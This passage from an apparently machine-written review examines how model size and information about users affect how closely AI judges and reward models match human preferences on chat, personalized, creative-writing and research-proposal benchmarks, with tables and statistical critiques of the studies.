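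### Where the gains level off

The pattern is less consistent among newer and much larger models. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 AI judges with up to 2.8 trillion parameters on 17 sets of answer pairs, nine of which have human labels. Seven of the judges belong to the Qwen3.5 family, and the table gives their pairwise accuracy in per cent on two samples of Arena votes, on HelpSteer2, and on average over the nine human-labelled sets.

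| Qwen3.5 judge | Arena votes (PPE) | Arena votes (140k) | HelpSteer2 | Nine human-labelled sets | Nine sets, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 47.4 | 57.1 |
| 2B | 53.6 | 51.6 | 62.0 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 4B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 58.0 | 64.9 |
| 9B | 65.0 | 61.4 | 72.8 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| 27B | 67.2 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 69.4 |
| 122B | 65.5 | 61.3 | 74.7 | 63.0 | 69.4 |
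| 397B | 66.2 | 61.7 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 70.0 |

Larger judges agree with people more often up to 27B parameters, apart from a dip at 9B on one set of votes. Beyond 27B, accuracy falls by nearly three points on average. Taken at face value, these results show non-monotonic scaling on pooled human preferences in accuracy, not just in loss.

There are good reasons to doubt that model size explains the average drop from the 27B judge to the 397B judge. The 122B and 397B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 10B and 17B respectively. By that count they are smaller than the 27B model, which uses all of its parameters. Cao and colleagues also screened the answer pairs with the 27B judge, keeping only those where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the answers, and this may have raised its score. Nearly half of the average drop comes from MT-Bench,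 where the 397B judge scores 51% and the 27B judge 63%. The study counts unreadable verdicts as errors, so some of the larger differences may reflect how the replies were formatted rather than how well the models judged.

The last column suggests a further explanation. Cao and colleagues asked every judge to compare the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. Without changing the models, they then used part of each data set to learn how much each quality mattered to the people who labelled it, and predicted the remaining labels from the judge's 87 comparisons. With these weights, accuracy no longer drops in the largest judges but rises or holds steady from 0.8B to 397B. The largest judges apparently detect the same qualities in the answers as people do but weight them differently when they choose a winner. Style control made a similar adjustment for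 WorldPM with four features instead of 87, and there too the larger model did better once the formula included the crowd's priorities.

Even with the right weights, going from 27B to 397B adds only 0.6 points. Returns at this scale are also modest in other model families. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.7T) beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash (291B) by two to three points on both samples of Arena votes and on HelpSteer2. Llama 4 Maverick (400B) and Llama 4 Scout (109B) score within about a point of each other on all three. Size is a poor guide when comparing models from different makers. Gemma 4, with 31B parameters, does about as well as Kimi K3, which has 90 times as many.

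### Strong judges, different crowds

Several studies from late 2026 compare recent AI judges with pooled human labels but don't isolate the effect of model size. They show how much a capable judge's ratings can still differ from those of a particular group of people.

AI judges match pooled human judgments most closely on simple ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten recent models to rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and compared their ratings with the averages of 10 to 15 people. On a seven-point scale, the models' average rating was typically only 0.11 points from the human average. Errors on individual sentences were larger for toxicity than for sentiment, and the human raters also agreed less about toxicity. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the rating scale, but no model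 was consistently the best.

AI judges agree with people much less on complex work than on ordinary chat. In *DSArena* (2026), people and AI judges compared data-analysis agents on the same 500 pairs of results, and the human and AI rankings correlated only weakly to moderately. Salinas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 for ordinary chat, so a judge's agreement with the public in one setting is weak evidence that it will agree in another. The human voters in *DSArena* favoured fast completion and attractive charts, while the AI judges put more weight on statistical justification and on how many tools an agent had used and how many files it had produced.

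*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested whether judges could predict people's preferences about advertising inside chatbot answers. A Qwen3 judge with 8B parameters, trained on human preferences of the same kind, did better than a majority vote of eight large models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel's vote matched only about half of the human labels, ties included. Adding judges to the panel had limited benefit because five of the eight, including those three, mostly agreed with one another.

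## Model size and the preferences of individual users

Each label in the previous section represented a group of people. When a judge predicts one person's choice, its accuracy also depends on how much information it has about that person. Some larger reward models do worse than smaller ones from the same family when they have no such information. The clearest case is the InternLM models' drop in accuracy between 7B and 20B. Larger judges usually do better when given samples of the user's writing or past choices.

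### How Personalized RewardBench makes its pairs

Ma and colleagues took their questions from LaMP-QA, a benchmark of questions that people had posted online. Each question comes with the asker's earlier posts and a rubric of about five points that the asker wanted an answer to cover. The benchmark has one question per person, with 767 on art and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture.

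Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, each up to 100 words long. The prompt for the chosen answer listed the rubric's points as things the user expected to see, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as things to avoid. Both prompts included the user's past posts. Human raters found both kinds of answer good by general standards.

The labels therefore follow from the two prompts, and no user chose between the answers. This makes the labels clean, but answers don't usually avoid what the user wanted on purpose. Two ordinary drafts would each cover part of the rubric, and deciding which is better would probably be harder.

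### Accuracy by size

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for every model family that Ma and colleagues tested at more than one size without further training. The last column combines the domains and counts every pair equally.

| Family | Size | Art | Lifestyle | Society | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| | 7B | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 71.4 |
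| | 20B | 63.2 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| Skywork V2 | 1B | 62.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 67.3 |
| | 3B | 60.9 | 70.4 | 69.2 | 67.3 |
| | 8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| RM-R1 | 7B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| | 14B | 64.8 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 |
| R3 | 4B | 62.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 66.3 |
| | 8B | 67.8 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 68.1 |
| | 14B | 66.9 | 70.1 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
| mR3 | 4B | 61.5 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| | 8B | 64.3 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
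| | 14B | 60.2 | 67.1 | 64.1 | 64.1 |

InternLM2's scores rise steeply from 1.8B to 7B and then fall in every domain. mR3's scores also fall in every domain from 8B to 14B. Skywork's 8B model scores higher than the 3B one on art and society but lower on lifestyle, and the two RM-R1 models score nearly the same. R3's overall score rises with each increase in size, despite a small dip on art.

R3 and its multilingual relative, mR3, are useful to compare because both start from Qwen3 models with 4B, 8B and 14B parameters and both write out their reasoning. Between 4B and 14B, R3 gains 3.6 points and mR3 loses 2. At 14B they are 5.8 points apart, more than InternLM2 loses between 7B and 20B. Differences in training mattered at least as much as size.

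### Checking the drop

If the two InternLM2 models' results are treated as separate samples, the drop from 7B to 20B is about 4 standard errors on society, 2.1 on lifestyle and 1.1 on art. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because both models judged the same pairs. The table contains 27 comparisons between neighbouring sizes, nine in each domain. After a Bonferroni correction for all of them, a difference must exceed 3.1 standard errors to be significant, and the only drop that large is InternLM2's on society. mR3's drop across all pairs is about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance.

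The 20B model is worse than the 7B model on these pairs, at least on society. But its 66% is typical for this benchmark, where most of the other reward models score between 64% and 70%. The 7B model is unusual because it has the highest overall score in the table and beats GPT-5.1 in all three domains, by 8 points on society. The comparison also includes only one trained model of each size, so a lucky 7B training run could account for part of the gap.

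Inconsistent figures in the paper are another reason for caution. To check whether the reward models were responding just to phrasing, Ma and colleagues had another model reword every answer and retested six of the reward models. The table for that test also lists the six models' accuracy on the original wording, averaged over the three domains, and these figures don't match the main results.

| Reward model | Average from the main results | Same average in the rewording test | After rewording |
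|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 59.5 | 58.3 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 68.0 | 67.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5 | 62.0 | 62.8 |

The first two columns of numbers should be identical, but they differ by up to about 6 points, and the paper's second version neither corrects nor explains the discrepancy. InternLM2's drop appears in both columns and in the rewording test, where it is larger. Skywork's curve changes from a slight rise to a steady fall. The other families' differences are mostly smaller than the discrepancy, so they support only weak conclusions.

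Style may also affect the results. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on part of the data, some using only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of", and others using only features such as length and punctuation. The classifiers distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones with 61 to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, and style clearly can't account for all of the labels. But many of the reward models score close to 65%, so a model that happens to favor one style could gain or lose several points.

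### What the judges had to go on

Because the reward models received no user profile by default, the main accuracy figure measures how much a model's general preferences overlap with users' personal rubrics. For instance, the doctoral student wanted advice about talking to the supervisor, which ordinary good sense would also suggest. InternLM2's drop in accuracy shows only that this overlap is smaller at 20B.

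Judges score much higher when they have information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 to 76% without a profile and 98 to 99% when it received the user's true rubric. The test was easy because Gemini had written the answers from those same rubrics, and the chosen answers share far more of the rubric's wording than the rejected ones do. Still, the result rules out noisy labels as the reason scores stop in the mid-seventies without a profile, and shows that the judges lacked knowledge of what the user wanted.

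When Ma and colleagues added the user's ten most relevant past posts to the input, average accuracy fell below the level with no profile. They attribute this to ordinary reward models being trained on questions and answers, not on collections of old posts. They then trained a separate model, a planner, to predict the rubric from the question and the posts. When they replaced the posts with the predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the no-profile baseline.

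These results are averages over each model family, so they don't show whether a predicted rubric helps the 20B InternLM2 model more than the 7B model. Comparing the two would directly test whether the drop comes from poor judgement or a lack of information, and it needs no new models or data.

### Fine-tuned 3B and 8B models

Ma and colleagues also trained personalized reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using five methods. Bradley–Terry is the standard method from the first section. SynthesizeMe adds a written description of the user. GPO (group preference optimization) learns to predict preferences from a few examples, PAL (pluralistic alignment) treats each user as a mixture of typical users, and VPL (variational preference learning) compresses information about the user into a hidden list of numbers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three domains.

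| Method | 3B, no profile | 8B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4 | 59.2 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 59.9 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 49.9 | 52.7 | 55.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 66.6 |

With Bradley–Terry and no profile, the smaller model scores 10 to 14 points higher, depending on the domain, but with VPL the larger one scores 4 to 13 points higher. Because the direction of the difference depends on the training method, it is hard to attribute to size. Adding the profile shifts the comparison in the 8B model's favour in four of the five methods, as one would expect if larger models make better use of information about users, but it moves the 8B model from behind to ahead only with PAL.

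None of these numbers is very reliable. The training pairs came from a personalized subset of Chatbot Arena votes with only 1,338 pairs in total, and the two Llama models belong to different releases. An earlier version of the paper reported a lead of at most about 3 points for the 3B Bradley–Terry model without a profile, and in that version adding the profile helped the model instead of hurting it. The column labels are also doubtful. The results section says the "no profile" models had no user information, but the appendix says the Bradley–Terry version already received some, and that the "profile" version added a summary.

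### Judging from a sample of someone's writing

Gains from size are steadiest in a test that gives every judge concrete information about the person. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each judge one text by an author and asked which of two further texts was closer to the author's style.

| Judge | News articles | Emails and essays | Genres absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
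| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.4 | 87.1 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| PersRM-R1 3B | 91.8 | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| PersRM-R1 7B | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rises with each increase in model size in both general-purpose families, by 9 to 20 points from smallest to largest. The last column covers blogs, interviews and chat logs, and matters only for the PersRM-R1 models, which Li and colleagues trained for this task. With three sample texts instead of one, the weaker judge, Qwen2.5 7B, gained up to 3.8 points. Llama 70B gained at most 0.3, although it had little room left to improve.

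A person who writes long emails may want short answers, so a text that resembles someone's writing may not please them. The several hundred test pairs also come from only six authors, which makes them much less informative than their number suggests. Some pairs may be easy for reasons unrelated to taste. Li and colleagues sometimes made matching texts by swapping a few words of an author's text for synonyms, and some of the non-matching texts were loosely related or off-topic passages from a language model. Still, the experiment shows that larger models are better at comparing texts with an example, which is a large part of what a personalized judge has to do.

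### Inferring tastes from past choices

A user's past choices are more direct evidence of their preferences, but each choice shows only what the user preferred, not why. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*) address this by having a language model predict each past choice and explain its prediction. They discard explanations that led to wrong predictions and select among the rest by how well they help predict held-out choices. The model uses the selected explanations to write a persona, a short description of the user. It then selects a few informative past choices, with explanations, as examples for the judge's prompt.

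Their benchmark has the confusingly similar name PersonalRewardBench. It contains choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 people from PRISM, a data set of conversations focused especially on values and controversial opinions. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test a judge that first infers from the user's history what this person is likely to want in the present situation, then writes weighted criteria and scores both answers against them. The table shows the accuracy of Llama judges that were prompted but not trained for the task.

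| Study and users | Information about the user | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, Arena | None | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| | Selected choices, explained | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | None | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| | Age, job and other demographics | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| | Selected choices, explained | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Arena | None | – | 56.4 | 57.0 |
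| | Past choices as they stand | – | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| | Criteria inferred from the history | – | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | None | – | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| | Past choices as they stand | – | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| | Criteria inferred from the history | – | 58.3 | 61.6 |

In Ryan and colleagues' results, a 70B judge scores about 2.5 points higher than a 3B judge when neither has information about the user. With explained examples, the gap is 8.8 points for the Arena users and 6.1 for PRISM. The examples widen the gap on PRISM by 3.4 points, which is about 2.6 standard errors if the four results are treated as separate samples. The increase looks larger for the Arena users, but it is based on far fewer pairs and is only about 1.5 standard errors.

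Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because both of their Llama models come from the same release. The larger model scores 0.7 and 2.0 points higher on the two sets without user information, and about 3.3 points higher on both with inferred criteria. These increases in its lead are no more than about one standard error, so they would mean little on their own, but they point the same way.

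Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. This selection keeps the accuracy of judges without user information near 50% whatever their size, so the rows marked "None" may understate how much size helps on ordinary pairs.

The kind of information a judge has about a user matters as much as having any. Larger judges had no advantage over smaller ones when given demographic facts, and almost none when given an unprocessed list of past choices. Ma and colleagues found much the same with raw posts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) varied the information instead of model size. It collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who later watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. Adding an annotator's own judgements and other such records to the prompt improved predictions of their new judgements by up to 9.9 points.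 The spoken explanations helped most, while logs of how the annotator had moved through the task often made predictions worse.

Larger models also seem to infer more about a user from the same history. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two on what they wanted from an AI system, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each generated persona matched its user's statement. Personas from the 3B model matched 26.5% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the 8B model and 56.1% for the 70B model. Personas from the 8B and 70B models matched a randomly chosen user's statement 46 to 47% of the time, so the 8B model did only slightly better than chance. The 70B model's advantage over random matching was statistically significant.

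A small judge can gain some of this skill from a larger one. The 8B model reached 61.6% on the Arena choices, almost level with the 70B model's 62.0%, when it wrote personas with instructions that Ryan and colleagues had optimized using the 70B model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test on LaMP-QA, the source of Ma and colleagues' questions. Judges received short user histories and ranked answers from six language models, and the researchers compared each ranking with one based on the users' rubrics. The average correlation rose from 0.54 for Qwen3 8B to 0.56 for the 32B model and 0.62 for the 235B model, and from 0.52 for Llama 8B to 0.60 for Llama 70B. So when judges had some information about the user, the larger ones did better on the kind of question that was harder for InternLM2 20B.

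The evidence is thin because each single-domain figure appears to come from one ranking of six models. A rank correlation over six items can only take values spaced 0.057 apart, and every single-domain figure matches one of those values. Swapping two neighbours in such a ranking can change the correlation by a full step of 0.057, and Llama's whole improvement amounts to four such steps across three domains.

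### How much training makes up for size

Training on the right choices can help more than using a much larger model. Ryan and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on choices by many Arena users, without personalization. The 3B version scored 69.0%, 7 points more than the 70B judge with explained examples. Size made little difference among the trained models. The 3B, 8B and 70B versions scored 69.0, 68.3 and 71.5% on the Arena set, where the differences between sizes are well within the margin of error, and 61.7, 64.3 and 63.5% on PRISM.

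Training specifically for personalized judging also narrowed the gap between model sizes. P-GenRM learns to write a user's criteria, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning that rewards picking the right answer and covering what the user asked for. The 8B version scored 72.7% on the Arena choices and 65.3% on PRISM, against 73.4% and 66.2% for the 70B version. The gap between the untrained models with inferred criteria was more than 3 points. Zhang and colleagues trained the 70B model by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, which may have lowered its scores.

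The 8B model improved further, to 75.9% and 68.1%, when it scored each answer 16 times with freshly inferred criteria and 8 times with the preferences of similar users. With only similar users' preferences, it fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, so most of the useful information was specific to the person.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, separate what a network learns about answers from what it learns about a user. The network scores every answer on J shared qualities, φ, and each user has a set of weights, λ, for how much those qualities count:

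r(answer) = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J

Ines, for example, preferred four sentences of advice on running to an eight-week plan. Suppose the plan scores 2 for thoroughness and 0 for ease of starting, and the short answer scores 0.5 and 1.5. If Ines's weights are 0.2 for thoroughness and 0.8 for ease of starting, the rewards are 0.4 for the plan and 1.3 for the short answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 29% chance that Ines chooses the plan. For someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the rewards are 1.4 and 0.8, and the chance of choosing the plan is 65%. In practice, the network learns the qualities from many users' choices, and a new user answers 10 to 20 questions to set the weights.

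In this design, a larger network can improve only the scores for the shared qualities, because the weights come from the user's choices. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 networks generally predicted preferences on PRISM better, but that the differences between sizes shrank as the training data grew. The labels were partly artificial, because the method needs several people's opinions on the same answers and PRISM lacks them. A language model therefore played the users and supplied 50 labels per prompt. In a separate test, 28 volunteers made 15 choices each and then preferred the method's personalized answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time. The default reward network has only 0.5B parameters, but this test didn't compare sizes.

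*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested much smaller models, rankers with 1 to 30 million parameters that pick one of 64 drafts for a user. Size made no consistent difference within that range. A fine-tuned 8B reward model picked better drafts on all nine data sets, as measured by overlap with a reference text. However, the 30-million-parameter ranker achieved 45 to 94% of the 8B model's improvement over a single draft, and it scored drafts in roughly a ten-thousandth of the time.

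## Model size and capability in judging creative writing and research proposals

Judging stories and research proposals takes more practice than judging answers to everyday questions, so the labels in this section come from trained annotators and working researchers. On two benchmarks that test whether AI can predict these judgments, many models do little better than guessing. The results also suggest that bigger and newer models have no advantage, but they are not good evidence about size. In creative writing, a 27B reward model scored no higher than an 8B one, but its English scores probably reflect a copying error. Some of the newest models scored near chance in AI safety research, where the benchmark has too few pairs to rank the models it compares.

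### Creative writing with the mistakes removed

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize good writing when the worse response has no obvious mistakes. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres. These include fiction, poetry and scripts, but also advertising copy and functional documents such as CVs and product manuals, so "creative writing" is a loose description.

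Two writing instructors outlined the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and scored responses from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant original enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no confounding difference such as a large gap in length.

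The labels therefore combine the preferences of a small panel whose rubric rewards originality. Someone who needs a product manual might prefer more predictable writing.

The selection rules also filter less than they appear to. Two of three annotators always agree unless someone scores the responses equally, so most of the filtering comes from the score gap. Length matching was also incomplete. Among the English pairs, the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for the preferred responses and 593 for the rejected ones, but these figures would be similar if the two responses in each pair were about equally long. A judge's preference for long or short responses could therefore still raise or lower its score.

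The table gives the reward models' pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork 8B (Llama 3.1) | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork 27B (Gemma 2) | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1 7B (DeepSeek-Qwen) | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 14B (DeepSeek-Qwen) | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
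| RM-R1 7B (Qwen2.5) | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The eight figures for scalar models average 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues call statistically indistinguishable from chance. They contrast this average with the best generative model's 81.8% and infer that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. But the six generative figures average 64.6%, so the gap between the two averages is 12 points instead of 29. One scalar model, RM-Mistral, is nearly nine standard errors above chance in English and level with the 14B generative model. Another, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so its poor results on fiction are unsurprising.

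Reasoning didn't reliably help the 14 prompted AI judges either. Claude Opus 4 scored 61.0% in English with its reasoning mode on, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, which has no reasoning mode, scored 68.7%. Reasoning before a verdict therefore doesn't by itself explain why the best RM-R1 model did so well. That 7B model predicted 82% of the English labels, so noisy labels don't explain the weak results elsewhere.

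### The 27B model's scores

The study's abstract reports that 27B models showed "no consistent improvement" over 8B ones. The conclusion goes further, stating that 27B models do worse than 7B ones and suggesting that current scaling laws may not apply to subjective preferences. The benchmark includes only one 27B model, so both comparisons depend on a single row of results for each language.

The English row looks like a mistake. It has the same accuracy as AceMath's row in seven of the eight genres, and the same overall average and standard deviation across genres. The only difference is on functional documents, where the 27B model has 49.0% and AceMath 48.0%. Two models from different developers, one of them made for mathematics, are very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point on everything from fiction (33.9%) to scripts (21.7%). Functional documents also make up roughly a fifth of the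 pairs, so a one-point difference there should have moved the average by about 0.2 points. Most likely, someone copied one model's row over the other's, and it is unclear from the published figures which row is genuine.

Excluding the doubtful row leaves the 600 Chinese pairs, on which the 27B model scored 51.2% and the 8B model 52.0%, a difference of well under one standard error. Even a large difference would be hard to attribute to size, because Skywork built the 8B model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 27B model on Google's Gemma 2.

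The error makes little difference to the finding that scalar models did badly. Leaving out the 27B model's English score and both AceMath scores raises the average from 52.7% to only 54.9%.

### Small genres and shared tastes

Ying and colleagues also describe "catastrophic" failures in particular genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. That score equals two right answers out of 11, and nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores are also multiples of one eleventh, which suggests the genre has only 11 pairs. With 11 pairs, the standard error is 15 points. A judge that guessed would get two or fewer right about one time in 30, and the study reports more than 300 genre scores, many of them for small genres, so some scores this low could occur by chance. The study states a minimum of 20 pairs per category in each language, but with 51 categories that would take 1,020 Chinese pairs,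 and there are only 600.

Some of the low scores are harder to dismiss. On English scripts, where the percentages are consistent with a set of 23 pairs, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, and three of them got only four pairs right. A judge that guessed would do that badly about once in 800 attempts. The judges seem to have shared preferences in scripts that are nearly the opposite of the annotators'. A score far below 50% can mean that a judge detects the difference between two texts but prefers the wrong one. Cao and colleagues found something similar in the largest Qwen3.5 judges, which regained their lead when the researchers reweighted the qualities the judges had detected.

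### Larger models within the same family

The only clean comparison of sizes among the reward models favors the larger one. The DeepSeek-Qwen version of RM-R1 scored 5.7 points higher in English and 12.3 points higher in Chinese at 14B than at 7B, or about 2.9 and 4.3 standard errors if the results are treated as separate samples. But the 7B Qwen2.5 version beat the 14B DeepSeek-Qwen version by 19 points in English and 11 in Chinese, so the choice of starting model mattered more than doubling the size.

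Ying and colleagues add that larger models judge more consistently across genres, citing a drop in standard deviation from 9.8 to 5.5. But the first figure is for the 7B model in Chinese, and the second is for the 14B model in English. From 7B to 14B, the standard deviation fell from 7.2 to 5.5 in English and rose from 9.8 to 13.2 in Chinese. The Chinese figures depend heavily on genres with very few examples, so neither change means much.

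Several developers entered both a flagship model and a cheaper one as prompted judges. Most of the parameter counts are undisclosed, but the flagship is presumably larger.

| Cheaper model | Flagship | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | 55.7 → 61.0 | 52.8 → 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5 → 65.7 | 52.2 → 62.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Lite | Doubao 1.5 Pro | 53.7 → 68.7 | 51.5 → 62.5 |
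| Doubao 1.6 flash | Doubao 1.6 thinking | 49.3 → 58.9 | 45.8 → 54.2 |

The flagship did better in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 15 points. OpenAI's models are the exception, with o3 scoring 48.1% in English and the smaller o4-mini 56.6%, though these two belong to different generations. The pairs in the table may also differ in more than size, particularly the Doubao 1.6 models, only one of which has "thinking" in its name. Still, the larger models generally did better, as Raychev and colleagues also found when they trained judges of creative writing from 0.6B to 14B parameters. This contradicts the claim that scale doesn't help.

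Comparisons between the prompted judges and the reward models are less reliable. Ying and colleagues report that the judges score lower than the reward models on average, but the two groups don't seem to have been tested on the same pairs. The percentages for Chinese non-fiction fit a total of 47 pairs for the reward models and 59 for the judges, so either the sets differ or the pairs were sorted into genres differently.

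### Choosing between research proposals

Judging a research proposal, unlike judging a finished story, also involves predicting what the work would find and whether it would matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with experienced researchers about proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Such agreement would be useful to anyone who wants AI to help choose research directions.

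The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 93 human proposals from a fellowship programme at Anthropic and asked it to infer what question might have motivated each one. They kept some of these questions and wrote others, for a total of 45, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored these 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three, scoring the proposals alone before discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

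The first round of scores was nearly useless as labels, because one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, but agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence afterward. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement to about 80%. Baig and colleagues applied both conditions and used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

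Each label is therefore one researcher's confident preference, chosen because colleagues would probably share it. To estimate how well a person would do on the test, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score at random from one of two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the labeller. The higher-scoring proposal matched the label in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

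They then tested 19 models released from late 2025 to the summer of 2026, each at its highest reasoning setting. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

### What 92 pairs can resolve

A judge that guesses on 92 pairs has an expected score of 50% with a standard error of 5.2 points, so it will score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time. Every model in the test scored within that range or at its edge. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been roughly even.

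The test is even worse at distinguishing one model from another. If two models give different verdicts on 30% of the pairs, the true difference between them must be about 15 points, by the formula for shared pairs, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The best and worst models are 19 points apart. Repeated proposals reduce the precision further, because a model that badly misjudges one proposal can get up to ten pairs wrong.

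A low score from a very capable model is striking, but as with other models, guessing is an unlikely explanation only if the score is below about 40%.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is less likely to be due to chance. It is about 2.5 standard errors if the two figures are treated as independent samples. The test therefore supports the conclusion that recent models did worse than the researchers, but not a ranking of the models or a claim that newer ones are getting worse.

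The test is even weaker evidence about size, because it compares models from eight developers rather than different sizes within one family. Size could improve or worsen performance even if scores stay flat across release dates.

### A different question from the one the researchers answered

Fable 5's 60% averages two very different results. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different motivating questions, and Fable 5 scored 69% on those, which guessing would produce only about once in a thousand tries. In the remaining 18, both proposals answered the same question, and Fable 5 must have been right on only about four of them to average 60% overall.

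The models' written justifications suggest why. The researchers and the models saw the same rubric, which included an instruction not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question. But when both proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' justifications were based on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. Some of their apparent lack of judgment was therefore a preference for proposals that followed instructions, as with the judges that disliked the annotators' favorite scripts. However, 18 pairs is a very small sample, and Baig and colleagues examined this split after seeing the results.

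Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models with larger changes tended to score lower.

The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them. That is little time to check whether an idea is new or an experiment feasible, so the labels may reflect first impressions that more reading would change. The models' reasoning was also brief, at most a few thousand tokens per pair. The comparison favors the researchers in one respect, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague while each model worked alone.

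Longer reasoning helped only one of the five models that Baig and colleagues tested this way. That model, Fable 5, rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Examples of past judgments helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models often used these examples to note which techniques a particular researcher liked. Similarly, judges of individual preferences gained little from an unprocessed list of someone's choices.

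### Tests where more capable models do better

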